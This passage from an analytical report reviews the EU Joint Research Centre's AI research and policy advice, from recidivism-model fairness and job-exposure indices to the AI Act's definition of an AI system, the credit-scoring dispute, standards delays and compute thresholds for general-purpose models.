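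The base rates are also flawed, because the records show who was arrested again rather than who committed another crime. If the police watch Maghrebi teenagers more closely, the teenagers' recorded rate will be too high, and a model trained on it will reflect policing as well as behaviour. Tolan and colleagues raised this possibility but had no data to test it.

Some of the groups are also small. Only about 57 of the Maghrebi young people did not reoffend, so each wrong label changes their false-positive rate by nearly two percentage points. The error bars in the paper show how much results varied between random seeds, but not the uncertainty from having just 855 people. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), researchers returned to the wider Catalan dataset, with 4,652 usable records, and set aside a fifth for testing. The uncertainty for small groups was so great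 that they considered reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible. The finding on foreigners as a whole deserves more confidence than the findings on particular nationalities because it rests on a larger group.

The records came from one region, so they cannot show whether the same pattern would appear under other police forces and courts. The reoffending was observed, but no judge or probation officer saw the models' predictions. Officials might have ignored the high-risk labels or trusted them too much.

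### Children and robots

Gómez's *Assessing the impact of AI on human behaviour* (2020) describes a HUMAINT experiment in which 20 children aged five to eight solved the Tower of Hanoi with a small social robot. Players of this puzzle move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The children completed 113 tasks in 72 sessions of 15 minutes. The robot took turns with some children, while others could decide when to involve it. Those who could decide did better when tested afterwards, although they varied widely in how often they involved the robot.

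The study is direct evidence that the timing of a robot's help can matter. It involved only 20 children and one puzzle, so it is weak evidence about classrooms, and it cannot show how years of living with such machines would affect a child's development.

The team's work on children's rights relied more on consultation. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, held a workshop in New York in June 2019 to prepare guidance on AI and children. The resulting priorities included better evidence and ways to put principles into practice. UNICEF issued a draft in 2020 and asked organisations to try it out. HUMAINT did so with the Honda Research Institute in Japan, using Honda's tabletop robot Haru. In related participation studies, children in Japan and Uganda told stories about fair and unfair behaviour, some involving robots. UNICEF published the revised guidance in November 2021.

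Sessions like these can raise concerns that adult designers would miss, but they record what particular children think. Piloting guidance mainly tests whether developers can follow it. Neither method measures whether children are better off as a result.

### Which occupations AI might affect

HUMAINT worked with the JRC's labour economists to study jobs. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) examined which occupations current AI research was most likely to affect. Jobs are difficult to compare directly with AI benchmarks, which often test tasks that few people do for work, such as playing Go. But playing Go well requires planning and memory, as many jobs do. The team therefore linked 59 work tasks to 328 benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities.

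Two surveys of workers and an American occupational database indicate how much each task matters in each of 119 occupations. One task of general office clerks, for example, is writing letters, memos or emails. Six researchers independently marked the abilities each task requires, discussed the results and then marked them again. All six agreed that writing an email requires "comprehension and expression" and "communication", and that calculating prices or budgets requires quantitative and logical reasoning. An ability counted as required if at least two of the six had chosen it.

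AI specialists then linked the abilities to benchmarks in the same way. Comprehension, for example, leads from the clerk's emails to language tests such as SQuAD, in which a system answers questions about a passage of text. To measure research activity, the team counted how many documents in AITopics, an archive of AI news and papers, mentioned each benchmark. An occupation's exposure is a weighted sum over the 14 abilities:

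exposure = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₄a₁₄

Each w is an ability's share of what the occupation requires, so the w's add up to one, and each a is the research activity on that ability. Using shares stops a single ability from counting too much in a job that needs many. A surgeon and someone who screens offensive images both need vision, but the surgeon also needs skilled hands, so progress in vision alone should affect the surgeon less.

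Electrotechnology engineers ranked highest in exposure to AI, and office clerks were at about the 80th percentile. Doctors and primary school teachers, who had been relatively safe from earlier waves of automation, were near the 71st. Lorry and bus drivers were at the 23rd and cleaners at the 3rd. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, mainly through abilities for handling ideas.

Some of the ranks are sensitive to the researchers' markings. When the team shifted the markings by one standard deviation in each direction, clerks stayed between the 66th and 86th percentiles, but train drivers moved between the 25th and 97th. The scores also correlated only loosely with three earlier measures of exposure (coefficients of 0.31 to 0.46).

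Research activity is a weak guide to what AI can do. As Tolan and colleagues acknowledged, a heavily studied problem may turn out to be a dead end, and researchers lose interest in a benchmark once systems have solved it. The activity counts also look unreliable. Go has by far the highest count of all 328 benchmarks, and DRIVE, a set of retinal images, has a higher count than ImageNet, the image test that made deep learning famous. "Go" and "drive" are ordinary English words, so many of the documents counted probably have nothing to do with the benchmarks. AI Watch's keywords could have caused the same kind of error.

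Whether AI's capabilities lead to job losses also depends on employers and customers. An employer has to find the software cheaper than the worker and reorganise the office around it, and customers may buy more if prices fall. A clerk with a writing tool might lose the job or might answer more letters. An occupation's percentile rank does not show which will happen, because some occupation would rank first even if AI changed no jobs. Tolan and colleagues thought AI would more often assist workers than replace them, but their method did not test that.

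Newer evidence comes from AIM-WORK, a survey the JRC ran with the Commission's employment department. In late 2024 and early 2025, interviewers phoned randomly sampled mobile numbers and spoke to 70,316 people across all 27 member states. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025) reported that 30% of workers had used AI for work in the past year. The share was more than a third in white-collar occupations and under 20% in the rest, including 6% in elementary ones such as cleaning, which broadly fits the 2021 ranking.

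The forecast did less well on social abilities. Tolan and colleagues had found little research on them and expected little effect in the near future. By the time of the survey, 38% of the workers who used AI discussed ideas with it and 19% used it for advising customers. (The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) calls these shares of all uses, but the full list adds up to well over 100%, so they must be shares of users.)

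Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that digital technology had not yet had a major effect on total employment. In 2025, studies of payroll records had mixed results. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark, while Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found falling employment among the youngest American workers in the most exposed occupations. AI has improved a great deal since these data were collected, so a small effect then offers little reassurance about the next few years.

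### Monitoring and management by software

The JRC's labour economists came to this subject by studying platform work, in which an app matches workers with customers. They surveyed internet users about it in 2017 and 2018 in the COLLEEM surveys. In the second survey, which covered 16 countries, about 11% of respondents had ever done platform work, but only 1.4% did it as their main job. The economists then asked whether ordinary employers were adopting the platforms' methods. They tested their questions in Germany and Spain in 2022 and 2023, then extended them to the whole EU with AIM-WORK.

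Digital monitoring means collecting data about workers through digital tools. Algorithmic management means using software to coordinate them, for example by drawing up rotas. In AIM-WORK, 37% of workers had their hours monitored digitally, 36% had their entry and exit monitored, and 14% were monitored by cameras. Software allocated working time for 24% and tasks for 21%, though the figure for tasks was 40% in Poland. This software may not use AI, so the figures for working time and tasks do not measure AI's influence.

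The economists sorted workers into six groups by how much of this they experienced:

| Group | What it involves | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | No digital devices at work | 6% |
| Tools only | Digital tools, but no monitoring or algorithmic management | 33% |
| Partial | Milder forms of both | 42% |
| Informational | Monitoring of computer activity, with automated evaluation | 9% |
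| Physical | Tracking of location, with automated instructions or shifts | 7% |
| Full | All the main forms together | 2% |

Workers in the "full" and "physical" groups reported more stress and less autonomy and flexibility. The "informational" group, common in finance, showed no significant harm. A single round of interviews cannot establish what caused these differences. Physical tracking is most common in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, where work may have been stressful and closely supervised before the software arrived. Respondents may also not know whether a manager or a program wrote their rota. The European Parliament's research service found that EU-wide surveys measure algorithmic management inconsistently, so it is risky to infer trends by comparing them (EPRS, 2025).

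Online platform workers still face much heavier surveillance. In a survey by the EU agencies Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters of them reported constant time tracking and half reported screen monitoring, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). EU law already regulates algorithmic management on platforms. The Joint Research Centre argued that the policy debate should now include regular employees who work under similar systems. Its figures support looking first at the "physical" and "full" groups, which together make up about one worker in eleven.

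### Education

The JRC's best-known work on AI in education consists mostly of expert judgement. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who had earlier worked at IPTS, wrote its 2018 report on AI's impact on learning and teaching. He drew on theories of learning and the way neural networks work, and did not run a trial in schools. He warned that because such systems learn from past data, schools might use them to automate old-fashioned teaching and spread it. This is a useful warning to anyone buying school software, but the report cannot show how often it comes true. Tuomi also wrote that software which follows pupils continuously could make some high-stakes exams unnecessary. The report appeared four years before ChatGPT, which can write pupils' essays for them.

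In 2020 the JRC published a foresight study on emerging technologies and the teaching profession. Like the 2001 ambient intelligence exercise, it used scenarios, here to raise ethical and teaching questions for schools. The scenarios can help a ministry or a teacher-training college decide what to discuss, but they do not measure pupils' learning.

DigComp, the European Digital Competence Framework, describes what people need to know and be able to do in a digital society, and course designers can build on it. The JRC published the first version in 2013. Version 2.2, from 2022, added examples about dealing with AI, such as recognising that a system may give biased results. *DigComp 3.0 European Digital Competence Framework* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025) succeeded it and includes generative AI.

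The new edition of DigComp, the European Commission's digital competence framework, has no separate section for AI. The relevant skills are spread across the whole framework because AI usually forms part of larger digital systems, according to SwissCore's *Europe’s new spellbook for computer wizards*. This makes sense for pupils who use AI inside a search engine or word processor, but it could make it harder for a school to see whether it has covered the subject. Around 300 experts and other interested parties contributed to the revision, according to the Joint Research Centre's *European Commission updates its digital competence framework* (2025). Their agreement is a reasonable basis for a curriculum, but it does not show that people who follow the curriculum use AI more safely. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys digital skills using DigComp's structure, but it asks people which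 activities they have carried out and does not test how well they do them.

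## Scientific advice on the AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The JRC wrote its 2020 definition of AI to count organisations, a use in which mistakes do little harm. A mistake in a legal definition can impose heavy duties on a harmless product or leave a harmful one unregulated. Researchers in Seville advised the Commission on such questions, first for the AI Act and later for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

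### What counts as an AI system

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that is developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and that generates outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people. The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

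The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each rewrote this definition before the three institutions agreed on a final text.

| Version | Core of the definition | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Software that generates outputs for human-defined objectives | Three groups listed in Annex I |
| Council, 2022 | A system with elements of autonomy that infers how to achieve given objectives | Machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches; no annex |
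| Parliament, 2023 | A machine-based system with varying autonomy that generates outputs for explicit or implicit objectives | None |
| Final Article 3(1), 2024 | A machine-based system with varying autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs | None in the article; a recital names the Council's two groups |

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the AI Act's final definition into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, pursues explicit or implicit objectives, infers how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence physical or virtual environments through them. Inference matters most in practice because the recital excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote.

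Many companies and governments thought the 2021 definition was too broad. The statistical methods listed in Annex I could cover a spreadsheet that fits a trend line, which few people would call AI. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name?*, nevertheless argued for a broad definition, with a dedicated AI Office free to tailor the rules to particular sectors and uses. The Act's structure also supports a broad definition, since most duties depend on what a system is for. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no duties under the Act. This answers the objection about the spreadsheet, but not objections about uses on the Act's high-risk list, where the definition alone can decide whether strict duties apply.

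### A credit scorer under three texts

Credit scoring is on that list. Suppose a bank uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the probability p that an applicant will fail to repay:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 0.9 × missed payments + 2 × share of income spent on debt

An applicant who has missed two payments and spends 40% of her income on debt has z = −3 + 1.8 + 0.8 = −0.4, which gives a probability of about 40%. The bank refuses her. A statistician chose the two variables, but a computer calculated the numbers −3, 0.9 and 2 from the records of past borrowers.

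Under the 2021 text, this scorer is clearly an AI system because Annex I includes statistical approaches. It is also high-risk, so the provider would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight.

The final text no longer mentions statistics, but its recital covers methods that learn from data how to achieve an objective. The scorer's numbers come from data, so it still appears to qualify. The banks disagreed, and the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) described the methods behind most credit scores as traditional and straightforward. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* that the Commission told member states in December 2024 that it considered these techniques AI.

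Two months later, a dispute between Commission departments over this method delayed the guidelines, according to *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The published wording allows two readings. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) took this to mean that many credit scorers might fall outside the Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties replied in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the exclusion covers regression only when engineers use it to improve an optimisation, and that regression that helps decide who gets a loan or a benefit would stay in scope.

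ICCL's reading fits the rest of the document better. The guidelines exclude such systems on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing, defined as following fixed rules without learning at any stage. The bank's scorer learned its numbers from labelled examples, like the spam filter that the guidelines give as an example of AI. The banks can point out, however, that the guidelines treat long-established use as a sign of basic data processing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

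### Words for general-purpose AI

The 2021 proposal sorted systems by their intended purpose, which works badly for a language model that can write a wedding speech or screen job applicants. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) recounts that the proposal did not precisely address such models, and that they became one of the most contentious subjects of the negotiations. The Council added rules for a "general purpose AI system", and Parliament added rules for a "foundation model".

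Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and a third JRC scientist wrote a paper comparing the competing terms in the drafts that preceded the final agreement. Their co-author was Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who had led the drafting of the proposal.

The paper first distinguished models from systems. A language model is a trained component, whereas a chatbot is a system that combines the model with an interface and other software. Parliament had defined a foundation model partly by its training on broad data at scale. The paper recommended defining the term by general-purpose capabilities, measured with standardised evaluations.

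The paper also found no need for a separate definition of generative AI if the definition of an AI system listed "content" among the outputs, as the Commission's and the Council's definitions did. Not all generative AI is based on foundation models. For example, a small network trained only to draw faces generates content but can't perform other tasks.

The final Act lists "content" and replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which it defines by generality and the ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. Both choices agree with the paper. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found that the boundary between models and systems is still unclear, which makes it hard to determine which company has which duties. For example, a firm that adds a filter to a chatbot built on someone else's model has changed the system, but retraining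 the model could give the firm a model provider's duties.

### Tracing the JRC's influence

AI Watch credits the JRC with an "instrumental role" in informing the Act's terminology and risk classification. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which set out the case for the proposal, only partly supports this claim.

On terminology, it cites the JRC's 2020 report as an analysis of existing definitions. It also describes the then unpublished second edition, so the officials had early access to the research. But they based the legal definition on the OECD's 2019 definition, whereas the JRC had started from the High-Level Expert Group's. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 896 academic records, and traced most regulatory definitions back to the OECD. When the OECD revised its definition in November 2023, the negotiators adopted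 very similar wording, including "content", which the terminology paper also favoured.

The high-risk list started from 132 AI use cases compiled by ISO, the international standards body. Officials screened these, along with cases from Parliament and the public consultation, against ten criteria, such as how severe and reversible the harm would be and whether people could opt out. They acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, so the list depended heavily on judgement. Outside contractors provided much of the supporting research. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for DG CONNECT, reviewed the risks, analysed 6,667 free-text consultation responses and estimated the costs of compliance.

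The case for JRC influence is stronger for the negotiations that followed. The JRC's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) says the centre helped policymakers define general-purpose AI, foundation models and generative AI, and gave advice at some of the most critical stages. Mazzini's part in the terminology paper makes this credible. But advice in meetings leaves few public traces, so outsiders can confirm that the JRC took part but not how much it changed.

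### Applying the Act to cases

In *The landscape of facial processing applications*, Hupont, Tolan and colleagues (2022) applied the draft AI Act's proposed risk levels to the whole field of facial processing. They found 37,194 papers on the subject from the previous ten years, of which only 211 described a specific application with some practical trial. They also searched the products of 183 companies. They selected 60 applications that appeared in at least three papers or were offered by at least one company, and assigned each a risk level based on their own reading of the draft Act.

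| Type of application | Number | Usual risk level | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | 20 | High if remote, otherwise minimal | Live police use in public mostly prohibited |
| Sorting people into categories | 7 | Transparency duties only | Possibly high in medical devices |
| Recognising emotions | 18 | Transparency duties only | High in recruitment, education, policing and some safety uses |
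| Other | 15 | Minimal | Transparency duties for deepfakes |

The same technique can therefore fall under very different rules. Matching a face against a database is high-risk when a camera does it at a distance, and mostly prohibited when police do it live in public. Unlocking a phone with one's own face carries minimal risk. Some high-risk applications, such as searching video for a specific person, were already well established in the market.

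The study also showed a practical problem with the draft's requirement that training data be "error free". Nearly 10% of the labels were wrong even in a carefully cleaned set of 42 million face images. The final Act requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". Industry had also objected to the stricter wording, so the change is weak evidence of the study's influence.

The classification is now partly out of date. The final Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and lists it as high-risk elsewhere. Many of the 18 emotion applications have therefore moved up at least one risk level.

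*Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2023) introduces a form that developers could use to classify their own systems. Each card has a table and a diagram of who interacts with the system. The table records the context of use, the users and other people affected, the main steps, and foreseeable misuse. Three further entries help determine the risk level: the type of product, whether it has a safety function, and the area of application.

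One example is a phone app that describes a scene to a blind user and names any friends who are present. Social assistance is not a high-risk area, but the card also lists remote biometric identification because the app recognises faces. A provider that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties would have to remove face recognition, and blind users would lose one of the app's benefits.

Two Commission policy experts, three scientific officers and an outside design expert developed the cards in a two-day workshop. Eleven scientists who worked on EU digital policy then read three completed cards and answered a questionnaire. They rated the cards on five-point scales, with averages of 4.09 for ease of understanding and 3.82 for providing the information needed to assess risk. Five of the eleven thought an important field was missing. None of them had to fill in a card, and the test did not check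 whether different people would reach the same risk level. The results suggest that specialists find the cards readable, but are little evidence of whether a small company could use one to classify its product correctly.

A 2021 report by Fernández Llorca and Gómez applied the High-Level Expert Group's checklist for trustworthy AI to autonomous vehicles. The checklist covers seven requirements, including human oversight, safety, privacy and fairness. A self-driving car contains several AI systems, which locate the car, interpret its surroundings, plan a path and communicate with people, so the report considered the checklist's questions separately for different parts of the vehicle. Human oversight, for example, could concern a passenger who wants to stop the car or a pedestrian who needs to know whether the car has detected her. The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to EU vehicle-approval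 law, so the analysis is most useful to the officials who write those rules.

### Standards and the delayed deadlines

The AI Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025. The JRC analysed the bodies' preliminary work plan in 2023 and has advised on the drafts since.

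In a 2024 policy brief, JRC researchers found that the international risk-management standards CEN and CENELEC might have adopted mostly deal with risks to an organisation and its objectives, whereas the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. A bank could follow such a standard and protect itself from bad loans and reputational damage without checking whether its credit-scoring system wrongly refuses applicants. Many existing standards also deal with how a company manages its work, so the researchers wanted ones that apply to particular AI systems, with requirements clear enough for an assessor to check.

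CEN and CENELEC missed the 2025 deadline. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became their first to reach public enquiry, and they were aiming to finish the main standards around the end of 2026. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators from the Council and Parliament agreed on new dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission was also late, and was still consulting on its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) in spring 2026, although the Act had required the final guidelines by February.

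### ECAT and online platforms

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) opened in Seville in April 2023. It helps enforce the Digital Services Act, which places the strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

DG CONNECT runs the investigations, and the Commission takes the decisions. ECAT's engineers and social scientists provide technical help by studying the companies' risk assessments and audit reports, inspecting documents about their algorithms, and running tests. To investigate whether a video app promotes extreme dieting to teenagers, for instance, a team could set up accounts for fictional 14-year-olds, vary what each one watches, and record what the app recommends. This would provide direct evidence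 of what the app shows those accounts, but finding out whether the videos harm real teenagers would require a different kind of study.

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging X 120 million euros for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers' access to data. Its investigation of X's recommendation system, the kind of question for which it created ECAT, was still open. ECAT's effectiveness is hard to judge because the public record usually does not separate its contribution from DG CONNECT's.

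### Thresholds for general-purpose models

The AI Act gives the Commission a similar enforcement role for general-purpose AI models, through an AI Office inside DG CONNECT. The Office had to decide which models count as general-purpose and which of those pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. From September 2024 to June 2025 the JRC coordinated a pool of outside experts on these questions, who wrote six reports (Joint Research Centre, *New JRC collection of external scientific reports*, 2025).

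One report, from the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examines training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It discusses two ways to estimate it. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the training time. The parameter method, for a typical language model, uses this approximation:

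operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring systemic-risk duties, so this model would fall below the threshold.

Three other reports proposed measuring behaviour more directly. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) would test models in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A report on high-impact capabilities would combine scores from many benchmarks into a few underlying measures, to identify models as capable as the most advanced ones. *A framework to categorise modified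 general-purpose AI models as new models* would compare a model's answers before and after a change, or use a proxy such as the compute spent on fine-tuning. Of the remaining two reports, one covered safety benchmarks. The other, the Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, covered how wide use can turn a model's biases into a problem for society.

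The JRC says this work informed the guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which rely mainly on compute. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the model above, that would be about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

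A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and the estimate is harder to dispute than test scores. But compute is only a proxy for what the experts wanted to measure. Better training methods get more capability from the same compute, and fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than the one-third threshold. The capability tests would address these weaknesses if regulators could keep them current and stop developers from training models to pass them.

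### Advice from inside the Commission

JRC scientists are Commission staff, so they can read unpublished drafts, join negotiations and learn which technical questions the lawyers need to answer. An outside academic would often see a text only after the main choices had been made. Commercial interests are also less of a concern than with advice from AI companies.

The JRC is part of the Commission, whose proposals it assesses. Its advice during the AI Act negotiations supported the Commission, one of the three negotiating parties, and much of that advice remains unpublished. The lead drafter of the text assessed in the terminology paper also co-wrote the paper. The JRC's *Transparency & oversight* page presents a paper in *Science* on AI risk evaluations that the JRC wrote with the AI Office, which will apply such evaluations. These papers are therefore not outside reviews of Commission policy,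 though co-authorship does not make their arguments wrong.

The expert pool brought in outsiders, whose reports carry a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The JRC still coordinated the work, and Fernández Llorca and Gómez edited the report by Burden and colleagues. Two of its four authors, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, had already written AI Watch's technology readiness study. Experts who have worked with the JRC before can start quickly, but they are less likely to question how it frames a problem.

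ICCL criticises the Commission's legal reasoning in the guidelines and does not accuse the JRC of bias, but the credit-scoring dispute illustrates the risk. Commission departments disagreed about whether a well-understood statistical method counted as AI, and the public saw only the ambiguous paragraph that resulted. If JRC scientists gave a clear technical opinion, publishing it would have let banks, campaigners and courts distinguish the scientific advice from the compromise.
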